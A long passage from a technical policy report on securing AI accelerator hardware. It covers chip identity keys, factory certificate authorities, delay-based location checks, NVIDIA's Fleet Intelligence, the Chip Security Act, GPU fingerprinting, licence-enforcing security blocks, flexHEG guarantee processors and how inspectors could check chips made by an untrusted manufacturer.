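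According to Gu and colleagues, only one of the GPU's security processors, SEC2, can read the identity key. They could not determine which processor produces the attestation report, because an NVIDIA talk and the patents identify different ones. They also read every control register that the host can address. In confidential mode, 1,042 of about 4.2 million reads still returned a value other than zero or an error. NVIDIA has not documented most of these registers, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them matters.

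NVIDIA certifies the GPU, supplies the reference values and runs the usual verification service. A customer can check reports locally instead, though NVIDIA warns that the revocation data may then be out of date. Even with local checking, the customer still relies on NVIDIA's certificates and reference values.

### A signing authority at each factory

NVIDIA has published more about the certificates in its network equipment. Its *TPM Certificates* covers switch trays, which connect GPUs to one another. Each tray has a separate security chip, called a TPM, with an attestation key that NVIDIA provisions before delivery.

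| Certificate authority or key | Where it is | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Root authority | A central NVIDIA service | The TPM authority's certificate |
| TPM authority | NVIDIA's headquarters | The facility authorities' certificates |
| Facility authority | Separate ones for each manufacturing facility | The certificates of individual devices |
| Attestation key | The TPM in one switch tray | That tray's reports |

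An intruder who stole one facility's signing key could certify any number of nonexistent switch trays. An ordinary verifier would accept the certificates because they lead back to NVIDIA's root. The intruder would not learn the private keys of real trays and could not issue certificates in another facility's name. But a verifier that only checks whether the chain ends at the root would not detect a certificate for a product that the signing facility does not make. To detect that, it would need a list of which products each facility makes.

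To recover, NVIDIA could revoke the facility's certificate and create a new authority from headquarters, without changing the root or the other facilities. Every genuine tray that the old authority had certified would fail its checks until it received a new certificate. If NVIDIA had a reliable record of the public keys in those trays, it could certify them again without replacing any hardware. An attacker with access to that record could add fake trays to it, so NVIDIA would want a copy that the facility cannot edit.

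The TPM also has an endorsement key, which the TPM's manufacturer certifies rather than NVIDIA. A verifier can use this key to check that the attestation key is inside a real TPM. Someone with only the stolen signing key would fail this check, though they could buy a genuine TPM for each fake tray.

The H100's certificate chain has a provisioner certificate in the same position as the facility authority. GPU factories could therefore each have their own provisioner certificate, but NVIDIA has not said whether they do.

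### Caliptra's device secret

AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA back Caliptra, the open root of trust, and CHIPS Alliance publishes its specification and circuit code. The H100 went on sale before Caliptra's first full release and uses NVIDIA's own design. In Caliptra, three values determine a chip's identity:

- The device secret is a random value that the factory leaves in the fuses in encrypted form. The chip derives its factory identity key from it. In the second generation of Caliptra, the chip can draw this value from its own TRNG.
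- The obfuscation key decrypts the device secret at start-up. The company that builds the chip puts this key into the design shortly before sending the layout to the foundry, or has a PUF supply it. A hardware engine does the decryption and puts the result in a key store that software cannot read.
- The field entropy is a further random value that the owner can burn into fuses after delivery. The chip combines it with the device secret to derive a second identity key, and the factory identity key signs a certificate for the second one.

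If the obfuscation key is a constant in the layout, it is a class key and the foundry knows it. Much like Intel's Global Wrapping Key, it then adds a layer of protection, but a single leak removes that layer from every chip of the design. Using a PUF avoids this, but PUF keys need error correction.

Field entropy defends against someone copying the device secret in the factory. Someone who kept a copy can calculate the first identity key but not the second. However, they can use the first key to certify a second key they made up, so the owner has to read the second public key directly from the chip, record it, and accept no other.

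This protects an owner against the factory. It does much less for a regulator who suspects the owner, because the owner may have chosen the field entropy. To prevent that, an inspector would have to supervise this step, as with any other key made at first use.

Caliptra's main advantage over NVIDIA's design is that outsiders can read the published code to see how the secret moves through the circuit. They still can't see what a particular company does on its test floor, or whether the chip it sells matches that code.

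### Measuring distance with a signature

To turn the delay of a signed answer into a maximum distance, the verifier first subtracts the time the chip needs for signing. If the answer takes a time *t*, of which the chip needs at least *p* to compute the signature, then the chip's distance *d* from the server is at most

*d* = *c*(*t* − *p*)/2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. An answer after 12 milliseconds, with 2 milliseconds for signing, puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. From a server in Singapore, that is enough to rule out mainland China.

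A slow answer doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the owner may have delayed it or the network may be congested. Using several servers narrows the chip's possible location, because it has to be within range of all of them. The verifier also has to know *p* accurately. If the chip can sign one millisecond faster than the verifier assumes, it can be 150 kilometres farther away than the formula allows.

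*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argued for this method. GPS is far more precise, but someone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment. Measuring delay locates a chip to within roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the algorithm, and probably needs no new hardware in the chip. IAPS estimated that a system could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

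The more precise algorithms rely on how fast signals usually travel over the internet, so an owner with a faster connection can make a chip seem closer than it is. Suppose a verifier has found that a delay of 20 milliseconds usually corresponds to a distance of 1,200 kilometres. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so an owner with a direct private line could answer in the same time from almost 2,000 kilometres away. IAPS lists such lines as a weakness. A verifier who uses the speed of light instead avoids this problem but gets a larger circle of possible locations.

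### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence is a free NVIDIA service, generally available since May 2026, that was designed to monitor the temperature, faults and utilisation of customers' GPUs. A program on the customer's servers sends data about the GPUs to an NVIDIA cloud service. Fleet Intelligence also collects signed measurements from the GPUs and has NVIDIA's verification service check them, daily or on demand.

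The service estimates the GPUs' location using data from the GPUs and network delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. NVIDIA first required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the tool, so that the US Commerce Department can audit which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. By comparison, NVIDIA runs several hundred thousand GPUs in its own cloud service. The article also reports that NVIDIA will check customers' sites after delivery.

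NVIDIA has not given a start date or said exactly how locations will be verified during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

According to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* documentation, Fleet Intelligence supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not in confidential mode. Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, have identity keys but can use the tool only without attestation. An auditor therefore receives a report on them from software that runs on a server the customer controls, and NVIDIA has published that software's source code. A customer who wanted to hide a missing GPU could probably alter the software to keep reporting it.

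Even on newer GPUs, the tool finds only chips whose operators run it. A GPU works without the tool, so a smuggler can leave it uninstalled. An auditor can notice that an enrolled chip has stopped responding, but the cause may be smuggling, a broken server or a chip in storage, and someone has to visit to find out which.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that leaders needed to add the Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of 5 December it had not passed that year's, so the Act was not yet law.

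The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that can prevent exported AI chips from reaching countries such as China. The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. The mechanism need not involve an identity key. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March text, which gives the department up to a year and lists software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move chips before it begins. This objection applies to any scheme that relies on visits, so a signed location check at random times would be a good complement.

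NVIDIA now offers a tracking tool and requires some customers to use it. This weakens an earlier argument by an industry group that includes NVIDIA, which said that tracking was untested and might be technically infeasible. The tool works with customers who cooperate, but nobody has shown publicly that it can withstand a customer who does not.

NVIDIA also objects to switches that could disable exported chips remotely, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). A location check does not need such a switch, since the chip only signs an answer. However, IAPS suggests that regulators could later disable or slow down chips that fail a check.

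Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* reports that Chinese authorities have alleged that NVIDIA's chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, which NVIDIA denies. Publishing the source code of the Fleet Intelligence program lets customers check what the program collects, but it does not settle the allegation, which is about the chips. Attestation cannot settle it either, because a valid report shows only that a GPU is running firmware NVIDIA has approved, and the Chinese authorities distrust NVIDIA.

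### Fingerprints instead of keys

An owner with a copy of the GPU's private key can pass every location check from an ordinary server in the approved data centre while the GPU is somewhere else. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider protecting the private key to be the main security problem for this kind of check.

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes recognising the GPU by its physical behaviour instead. Manufacturing variation causes slight differences between two GPUs of the same model, as it does between PUFs, but measuring the differences between GPUs needs only software and works on chips already on sale.

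1. Before the sale, the verifier picks random numbers called seeds. It runs a test program on the GPU with each seed and records the results.
2. After the sale, the verifier sends one of these seeds and starts a timer.
3. The GPU's many processors race to read and increase a shared counter. The seed determines which thread in each processor takes part and how long it waits before each round.
4. The order in which the processors reach the counter depends on small differences in the hardware. The GPU returns this order as its fingerprint.
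5. The verifier compares the fingerprint with the recorded ones and checks the time. It never uses the same seed again, so the owner cannot replay an old answer.

Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in all. They used eight of each ten runs as the record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 97.3 to 99.5 percent). When they took the better match from two runs, they identified every GPU correctly (interval 98.5 to 100 percent). In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

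These are good results for a first attempt, but the test was easier than a real check because the program only had to pick the closest of 24 known GPUs. A verifier also has to reject GPUs that are not on the list, and would need to know how often an unlisted GPU comes close enough to pass. Tee and Happel say that the method needs tests on more GPUs and seeds, and that nobody yet knows whether fingerprints survive transport, restarts and changes in temperature.

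Timing looks like the hardest problem. One run takes about 2.9 seconds, while a location check depends on milliseconds. If an owner declares a GPU in Singapore but has moved it to Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, forwarding the challenge there and the answer back adds about 45 milliseconds over fibre, or 1.6 percent of the running time. The owner could hide the move by making the program 1.6 percent faster, for example by raising the GPU's clock speed. To keep the error below 150 kilometres, the verifier would need to know the fastest possible running time to within one millisecond, or about 0.03 percent. A much shorter program would help, but it would probably collect less information about the chip.

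The owner might also learn to imitate the GPU. The code is public, and at 2.9 seconds per run an owner could collect almost 30,000 fingerprints a day from one GPU and use them to train a model that predicts the rest. Tee and Happel accept that their method is secure only if nobody can do this quickly enough, but they have not tested whether anyone can. They suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who has learned to predict the results of some cannot be sure which one comes next.

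Checking a GPU once a day for five years requires 1,825 seeds. With eight recorded runs per seed, registration would mean running the program on each GPU for almost 12 hours before its sale. As with recorded PUF responses, anyone who copies the verifier's database can answer in place of any GPU in it, and an OSAT that did the measuring could keep a copy.

A verifier could ask for both a signature and a fingerprint. An attacker would then have to extract the key and also either imitate the GPU or steal the database.

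## Keys for licensing and guarantee hardware

A location check requires the chip to produce a signature, whereas a chip with a usage licence stops working unless it receives a signature from someone else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses both, along with reports on what an accelerator has computed and checks on how many accelerators work together in a cluster. Each mechanism depends on a different key, so each has a different provisioning problem.

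| Mechanism | Keys it depends on | What provisioning has to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's identity key | Nobody else has a copy, and the key belongs to a real chip |
| Usage licence | A verification key in the chip and a private key held by the licence issuer | Every chip has the right public key, and nobody steals or loses the private one |
| Workload report | The identity key of the part that watches the accelerator | Nobody has a copy, and the part stays attached to its accelerator |
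| Cluster check | Session keys that accelerators send one another | Every accelerator has a correct list of the others' public keys |

### A licence check in thousands of places

Petrie proposes building the licence check into thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, spread across the accelerator. Each block does some simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its permission runs out. A smuggled chip in a shielded room might never receive an "off" command, but it would not receive new permissions either. The procedure has five steps.

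1. When the power comes on, the block sets its usage allowance to 0 and draws a 128-bit random nonce from its own TRNG.
2. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks, and the owner sends them to the licence issuer, which might be a regulator or a group of countries.
3. The issuer signs each nonce with its private key. The signature is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key in mask ROM. If the licence matches its current nonce, the block increases its allowance by a fixed amount.
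5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At 0, the block stops working.

The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice. If a million chips with 10,000 blocks each received two licences per block per day for five years, the issuer would sign about 3.65 × 10¹³ nonces. The chance that a new nonce matches any of them is about 10⁻²⁵. An attacker could make a match more likely by disturbing the TRNG, so Petrie suggests combining several noise sources with XOR.

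The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block. A compact version needs about 9,000 gates, from which Petrie estimates roughly 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would contain 400 million transistors, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker with an ion beam would have to alter thousands of blocks without damaging the working logic beside them. Petrie aims to prevent even a secret project with a billion dollars from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation, so an attack that unlocks a few chips at great expense would not defeat the scheme.

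### No secret, but no identity either

The blocks hold only a public key, so neither the factory nor the owner can copy a secret from them. The most valuable target is therefore the issuer's private key. A thief could use it to sign unlimited licences for every chip with the matching public key. Because that public key is in the photomask, nobody could replace it in finished chips.

Another weakness of the main design is that a random nonce does not show which chip it came from. An owner with permission to run 1,000 chips could keep them switched off and send in nonces from 1,000 smuggled chips instead. The licences would limit how many chips run but not which ones. To prevent this, each chip could sign its nonces with an identity key, but then the scheme would again depend on a secret in the chip.

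A variant that Petrie designed for a different purpose offers a simpler solution. Because it is hard to check that a TRNG is trustworthy, some blocks could instead build each nonce from a unique block number and a counter. The block burns one antifuse for every licence it uses, so 2,000 antifuses are enough for daily licences over five years. A licence for one block number does not work in any other block, so an owner gains nothing by lying about the number.

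The block numbers can be public, but the factory must never reuse one. If an OSAT wrote the same numbers into two chips, their counters would also match, and one set of licences would work on both. The issuer would see nothing unusual. Adding a random number to the nonce would expose the fraud, because the two chips would then need separate licences for the same block numbers.

### Blocks that share a secret with the issuer

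A large quantum computer could calculate the issuer's private key from an elliptic-curve public key. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block in each chip, including some with quantum-resistant signatures and some that use no public-key cryptography.

In one variant, each block has a 256-bit AES key in antifuses and the issuer has a copy. The issuer encrypts the nonce with this key, and the block checks the result. The blocks would be small. With the 11,100-gate masked AES core that Moradi and colleagues built, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.6 percent of an H100's transistors. Petrie also concludes that the blocks would be small, but assumes a protected AES core of 20 square micrometres in a 40-nanometre process. That figure must be a mistake, since only a few dozen gates would fit in that area.

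Keeping the keys safe is a bigger problem:

10,000 keys × 32 bytes = 320 kilobytes per chip
320 kilobytes × 1,000,000 chips = 320 gigabytes

A thief could fit all ten billion of these keys on a portable drive. The database would hold about 380 times as many keys as SK Telecom's, and the issuer would need access to it whenever it issued licences. The issuer could instead calculate each key from one master secret and the block's number. It would then need to guard only the 32-byte secret, but anyone who stole that secret could unlock every chip.

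Another variant uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the issuer, the nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence consists of those 50 bits. The secrets take up 12.5 megabytes per chip, or 12.5 terabytes for a million chips. Each licence reveals part of the secret, so Petrie would issue licences monthly and allows for about 100 in five years, including those needed after restarts.

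By then, an attacker who had kept every licence would know up to 5,000 of a block's bits. A new nonce would select about 25 known bits and 25 unknown ones. Trying all 2²⁵ combinations of the unknown bits at one per second would take about 390 days. That estimate is for an average nonce. One that selects only 15 unknown bits would take at most nine hours, while one that selects 35 could take 1,100 years. If the block issued a new nonce after every wrong answer, each guess would succeed with probability (3/4)⁵⁰, or about one in 1.8 million, and the average time would fall to about 20 days. The block should therefore keep its nonce until it receives a valid licence. The attacker can still get a new nonce by restarting the chip, but that also resets the allowance of every other block to 0.

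On the other hand, random selections overlap, so 100 licences would typically reveal about 3,900 bits rather than 5,000. The attacker also has to forge licences for thousands of blocks, though they can work on many at once.

| Variant | What the block stores | What the issuer stores for a million chips | What the factory must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and TRNG | A public key | A private key | The public key in the mask |
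| Signature and counter | A public key, a block number and a counter | A private key and a list of block numbers | The mask, and no repeated numbers |
| AES | A 256-bit secret | 320 gigabytes of secrets | Secrecy of every key |
| No cryptography | 10,000 secret bits | 12.5 terabytes of secrets | Secrecy of every bit |

Petrie assumes that a trusted facility writes the secret bits. Most design houses don't have one and would need encrypted injection or a chip that generates the secrets and sends them out encrypted. If the tester burns antifuses one at a time, at an assumed 10 microseconds each, writing the AES keys takes 26 seconds per chip and writing the 10,000-bit secrets takes 17 minutes. At the tester price assumed earlier, that costs 71 cents per chip for the AES keys and $28 for the 10,000-bit secrets.

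Licence secrets have one advantage over an identity key, in that a stolen secret is useful only in the chip it came from. Secret-based blocks could also provide a second line of defence if someone steals the signing key. For this, 100 of them per chip might be enough, and the database for a million chips would shrink to 3.2 gigabytes with AES.

### Hardware that checks the workload

A simple licence allows or forbids all use of a chip. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, that would also monitor what the accelerator is doing. A guarantee processor would do the monitoring, and a secure enclosure would protect both it and the accelerator from tampering. The processor might count the operations used to make a model and sign a certificate that the total stayed below an agreed limit. An inspector could check the certificate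 without seeing the model.

The signing key must be secret and unique to one guarantee processor, like an identity key, but its theft could do more damage than the theft of an identity key. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme for counting operations, each accelerator sends its records along with its data, and the recipients add those records to their own. Someone with one stolen key could pose as a guarantee processor, feed in the results of a large unreported training run, and report a count close to zero for them. The count in every later certificate in the cluster would then be too low.

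Guarantee processors also need one another's public keys. Each generates a session key for its outgoing data, encrypts that key with the approved recipients' public keys and sends it to them. As with the H100's session keys, nobody in the factory can copy these keys, but a false entry in the list of public keys would let an outsider join the cluster. The accelerator manufacturer would normally supply this list. For an international agreement, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production should publish its own list, so that anyone can compare them. Comparing the lists would also reveal a certificate for a guarantee processor that only one party claims to have seen.

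### Updates that need several signatures

The rules will change, so the guarantee processor has to accept new firmware. A single update key would let whoever holds it remove the rules. Petrie and Aarne instead give the processor the public keys of *n* parties and have it install firmware *f* only if at least *k* of them have signed its hash:

number of parties *i* for which Verify(*pk*ᵢ, H(*f*), *s*ᵢ) succeeds ≥ *k*

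The factory has to install all *n* public keys correctly. If it replaced *k* of them with its own, it could approve updates alone. The parties can set different thresholds for different kinds of update, such as a large majority for new firmware and a smaller one for changing a limit within an agreed range. Changing the list of signers is the most sensitive update, because *k* parties could use it to exclude the rest.

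An owner who dislikes a new rule could refuse to install the update that adds it. Petrie and Aarne would therefore combine updates with licences that state the oldest firmware version allowed. If licences last three months, the owner can delay an update for up to three months. If the processor measures the licence period by counting clock cycles rather than with a secure clock, the owner can also save unused licence time by leaving the accelerator idle.

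### A key in the enclosure wall

The enclosure can contain a PUF made from a conductive mesh in its wall. The guarantee processor measures the mesh's electrical properties and derives a key from them. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the processor can no longer derive the key and its certificates fail. The PUF doesn't need a battery, unlike a sensor that constantly monitors for intrusion, but deriving the key may take seconds. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding active sensors, which can respond in milliseconds.

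This key must be enrolled after final assembly, at the company that closes the enclosure, rather than at a chip factory. Until the enclosure is closed, there is no finished wall to measure, and joining the parts would change any earlier measurement. The guarantee processor can derive the new key pair itself and sign the public key with an identity key from its own factory, but an inspector should still watch the enrolment, as with a chip key made at first use.

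The PUF can show only that the wall has not changed since enrolment. If the assembler hid a probe inside before then, the enclosure key will still work normally. The error-correcting code also has to tolerate changes from heat and ageing, but not those from a small hole.

Repairs are also difficult because opening the enclosure destroys the key. If 5 percent of accelerators fail each year, an enclosure with eight has a 34 percent chance of at least one failure in a year, and an enclosure with 72 has a 98 percent chance. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open an enclosure and suggest including spare accelerators instead. Any repair that does open the enclosure requires a new enrolment, possibly in the data centre of the government under inspection.

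Losing the key makes certificates impossible but does not necessarily stop the accelerator from computing. The designers could prevent this by encrypting its firmware with the enclosure key. Petrie and Aarne warn that this may fail against a capable attacker, because a single unencrypted copy of the firmware, perhaps from a dishonest employee, would let the attacker run every accelerator whose enclosure they open.

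### Adding the hardware later

Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with a built-in guarantee processor would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. Retrofitting a guarantee processor would be faster. It could go into a spare expansion slot or replace the network card, which already handles the data an accelerator exchanges with the rest of the cluster.

A guarantee processor included in the accelerator's photomasks is present on every die. Retrofitting one requires extra supply-chain security, because accelerators work normally without it and someone can divert them before another company installs it. The installer also has to record which guarantee processor belongs to which accelerator. Otherwise, an owner could attach the guarantee processor to an idle accelerator and collect accurate certificates while another accelerator does the forbidden work.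 If the accelerator has an identity key, the guarantee processor can request a signature from it, but an owner who has extracted that key can forge it. A sealed enclosure around both parts is better protection, but the installer then has to certify the accelerator, guarantee processor and enclosure together.

### Custody of licence and update keys

Petrie recommends keeping the licence keys in certified HSMs, requiring several parties to cooperate in using them, and giving each batch of chips its own key. The issuer has to protect the keys from destruction as well as theft, because the chips that depend on a key would stop working permanently if someone destroyed every copy of it. This requires encrypted backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

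Requiring several signatures helps protect against stolen keys but can increase the risk from lost ones. The table is for five parties who each hold one key, assuming each key has an independent 5 percent chance of being stolen and 5 percent chance of being lost during the life of the chips.

| Signatures required | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
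| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring signatures from three of five parties is a reasonable compromise, though the risks are higher if the parties use the same model of HSM and it has a flaw. The chip can check the signatures separately, which requires more public keys and more time in every block. Alternatively, the parties could use threshold cryptography to produce one joint signature, so each block needs only one public key.

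Licence keys are harder to guard than update keys because the issuer uses them constantly. The parties can keep update keys offline and meet a few times a year to sign. Daily licences for 10,000 blocks in each of a million chips would require about 116,000 signatures per second. The issuer could reduce this to about 12 per second by signing one combined hash of all the nonces from a chip and sending each block the few hashes it needs to check that its nonce was included. Even then, no person could review every request, so the HSMs would have to follow automatic rules, such as a quota for each owner. An intruder who changed the rules could get valid licences without stealing a key.

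Longer licences reduce the load and leave time to repair a broken connection. Petrie suggests making them valid for several days and using satellite links or physical delivery of storage devices in emergencies. But the allowance returns to 0 at every restart, so a data centre that lost both power and its connection could not resume work until new licences arrived. The same rule seriously hinders smugglers, because chips lose their remaining allowance when unplugged.

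### Licences required by law

In May 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who designed chips as a physicist, was planning a bill to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, does not require this. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft of the act prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

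Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, and Infobae reports that each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. That would make the verification key and the issuer's private key the most important keys. If chips already in use had to comply, the check would have to be in their firmware. The manufacturer's firmware-signing key would then be just as valuable to a thief, who could use it to sign firmware without the check.

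The main political objection is that a licence key gives its holder power over other people's chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that governments could use hardware controls for surveillance and to suppress legitimate activities. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the argument that compulsory tracking could drive foreign buyers away from American technology. They would have a stronger reason to leave if Washington could also shut down their chips. Export Compliance Daily reported in 2025 that some policy experts feared a tracking rule would lead to more intrusive controls. Foster announced his licensing bill before the tracking bill had become law.

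NVIDIA has responded to such proposals by saying "There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". A licence check need not be secret, since its design and public key can be published. But publishing them does not limit what the issuer can do with the private key.

Sharing the key among several countries would prevent any one of them from issuing licences alone, but it does not give the same protection against a shutdown. The chips stop if too few countries sign licences, whereas refusing to sign an update only leaves the old rules in force. If licences need signatures from four of five countries, any two can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If licences need only three signatures, a shutdown requires three countries to refuse.

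Petrie and Aarne suggest a guaranteed minimum, a basic set of rules that would always let the accelerator run at reduced speed and that no later update could remove. Owners would then have less to fear from the issuer. But nobody could fix a security flaw in the basic rules without the owners' cooperation. The parties would also have to agree on the reduced speed, because a high one would leave the licences with little force and a very low one would hardly differ from a shutdown.

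## Checking the chips when the manufacturer is not trusted

Sharing a licence key among several countries limits what any one of them can do to the others' chips, but it does not help a country that has to rely on attestations from chips that a rival designed or made. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers a government that gets its chip designers, foundries, cloud companies and users to work together to deceive an inspecting state. Most hardware security research assumes that only some of these parties are dishonest.

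The inspecting state needs evidence for three claims:

- The design has no hidden path to the key, such as a debug command that only the designer knows.
- The chips match the design.
- Each chip created the private key behind its own certificate, and nobody has a copy.

A chip that faithfully copies a bad design would satisfy the second claim but not the first. A well-designed, correctly made chip could still contain a key that someone recorded on the tester.

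### A design both sides can read

Experts can search a published design for hidden paths more easily than an unpublished one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests adapting open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, after an international review in which the designers justify every choice. A deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary design decision. The paper's example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a US standard for random number generation, which many people suspect the National Security Agency of weakening. States that still distrust an existing design could develop a new one together.

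Publishing the code for a root of trust does not prove that the accelerator depends on it. Baker and colleagues warn that the published root of trust could be a decoy. The review therefore also has to cover the connections between the root of trust and the rest of the accelerator, which are part of the designer's proprietary circuit.

### Taking a sample apart

A laboratory can check whether a chip matches its design by removing the chip's layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. Software then compares the pictures with the layout, or uses them to reconstruct the gates and their connections. Chip companies already use these methods to investigate failures and patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but Baker and colleagues point out that a laboratory could save time by grinding many copies of the chip down to different layers and photographing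 them in parallel. It could also examine only the security circuits.

Pictures of a chip may not reveal changes to its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. By altering them, a foundry can change how a transistor behaves without changing its shape. This could make a random number generator predictable and let the foundry work out the keys. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, writes that electron microscopes cannot see these changes, while Flashbots says that destructive methods have detected them. An inspecting state should test its laboratory on chips with known dopant changes before relying on it.

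### How many chips to sample

If a fraction *p* of the chips are altered, a random sample has a probability of 1 − *p* of being clean. The probability that *n* samples include at least one altered chip is therefore

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 percent of the chips are altered, a laboratory that examines 300 has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered chip. This assumes that it recognises every altered chip it examines. If it recognises only half of them, each sample has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing an alteration. The probability of finding at least one then falls to 78 percent, and the laboratory would need about 600 samples to get back to 95 percent.

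If a foundry changes the photomasks for the whole production run, every chip is altered, so one sample is enough. To alter only some chips, the foundry must use a second version of at least one mask or edit chips individually. With one extra mask and a single lot of wafers, it could make 1,200 altered accelerators at the yield assumed earlier. The table is for a million accelerators that cost $30,000 each.

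| Altered chips | Chance of finding one with 300 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance | Value of the destroyed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | 300 | $9 million |
| 1,200 (one lot) | 30% | 2,500 | $75 million |
| 10 (targeted) | 0.3% | 259,000 | $7.8 billion |

The harm a few altered chips could do depends on the agreement. Aarne and Petrie note that secretly training a large model would require many compromised chips, but stealing a powerful model from protected hardware might require only one. They propose testing about one in every 1,000 finished devices, which would have a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered ones.

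The inspecting state has to pick the samples itself after the manufacturer hands over the chips, or the manufacturer will supply untampered ones. Even then, sampling cannot detect a copied key, because copying does not alter the chip.

### Looking through the back of a chip

A method that leaves the chip intact would let inspectors check the chips that people will use. Silicon is transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 nanometres and longer. Huang removed the infrared filter from an ordinary digital camera, shone infrared light through the back of a chip on a circuit board, and photographed the reflections from the lowest metal layer. He calls the method IRIS, for "infra-red, in situ". He later built a machine that scans a whole chip in minutes, which he describes in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* on his blog, bunniestudios.

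The wavelength limits the resolution to about one micrometre. In a 130-nanometre process, the machine has a reasonable chance of counting all the logic gates. At 22 nanometres, it can rule out the presence of more than about two dozen extra flip-flops, the small circuits that store one bit each. In the most advanced processes, hundreds of extra gates could go undetected.

Huang therefore combines the pictures with a scan chain, a built-in test path that loads bits into the chip's registers and reads out the logic's output. A malicious circuit could detect the test and output the correct results, but it would need extra gates. The pictures limit how many extra gates there can be, and designers can make the test complicated enough that faking the results would require more gates than that limit.

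Some hidden paths to a key need hardly any gates. According to bunniestudios' *Non-Destructive Silicon Imaging (and Winner of Name that Ware December 2022)* (2023), infrared pictures could miss a test path connected to an unused pin, or a change in the upper wiring that uses spare gates. Fuse memory is a particular concern because foundries do not let even chip designers see its circuits, and a back door that a foundry built into every fuse block would look normal.

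The latest results are for the Baochip-1x, a 22-nanometre microcontroller with a package designed for infrared inspection. Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026) shows that infrared pictures reveal every block of memory and the number of columns in each, but not individual rows. Someone at the foundry might be able to add a row, which could be enough to hide a copy of a key. Huang thinks the pictures would probably reveal an added row at 22 nanometres but cannot rule out that they would miss it. The attacker would also have to hide the circuit that uses the row.

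Huang (2026) announced in *Our Campaign Has Launched!* on 2 March that buyers could pre-order a board with the chip. According to bunniestudios' *Baochip-1x*, the company Crossbar designed most of the chip, and Huang added open-source processor cores. The code for every part that computes on data is public, but the USB circuit, the internal bus and the analogue parts remain closed. This is progress for small security chips, but AI accelerators have much smaller features. A state could put a separate 22-nanometre security chip beside each accelerator. It would then have to keep the two together, as with a retrofitted guarantee processor, and the accelerator itself would remain largely unchecked.

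Infrared inspection also conflicts with protecting the chip from its owner. The back of the chip must be exposed, which rules out the usual protective meshes and epoxy coatings. The manufacturer could add a coating after the inspection, but later inspectors would see only the coating. Scan chains cause a similar problem because an attacker can use them to read the chip's internal state. Disabling them permanently after the first inspection would prevent this, but nobody could then repeat the test.

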